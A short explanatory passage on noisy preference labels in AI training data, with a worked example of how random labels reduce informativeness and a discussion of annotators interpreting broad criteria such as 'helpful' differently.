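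If some labels are random, removing them can make the set more informative. Suppose 200 of 1,000 preference labels are random. They shrink the apparent preference by a fifth, so for a close choice the full set is only as informative as 0.8² × 1,000 = 640 genuine labels. Removing the 200 would leave 800 genuine labels. Nobody can identify the random labels perfectly, but asking 50 of the questions twice adds only 5 percent to the work and shows which kinds of question get unstable answers. A developer could then rewrite or drop those questions before asking experts to label more of them.

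Asking annotators the same question twice won't always reveal that they interpret it differently. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting, and both will seem reliable because their answers are consistent. Concept labels have the same weakness if the concept is as broad as helpfulness. A narrower criterion, such as whether the answer tells the patient when to see a doctor, leaves less room for different interpretations.
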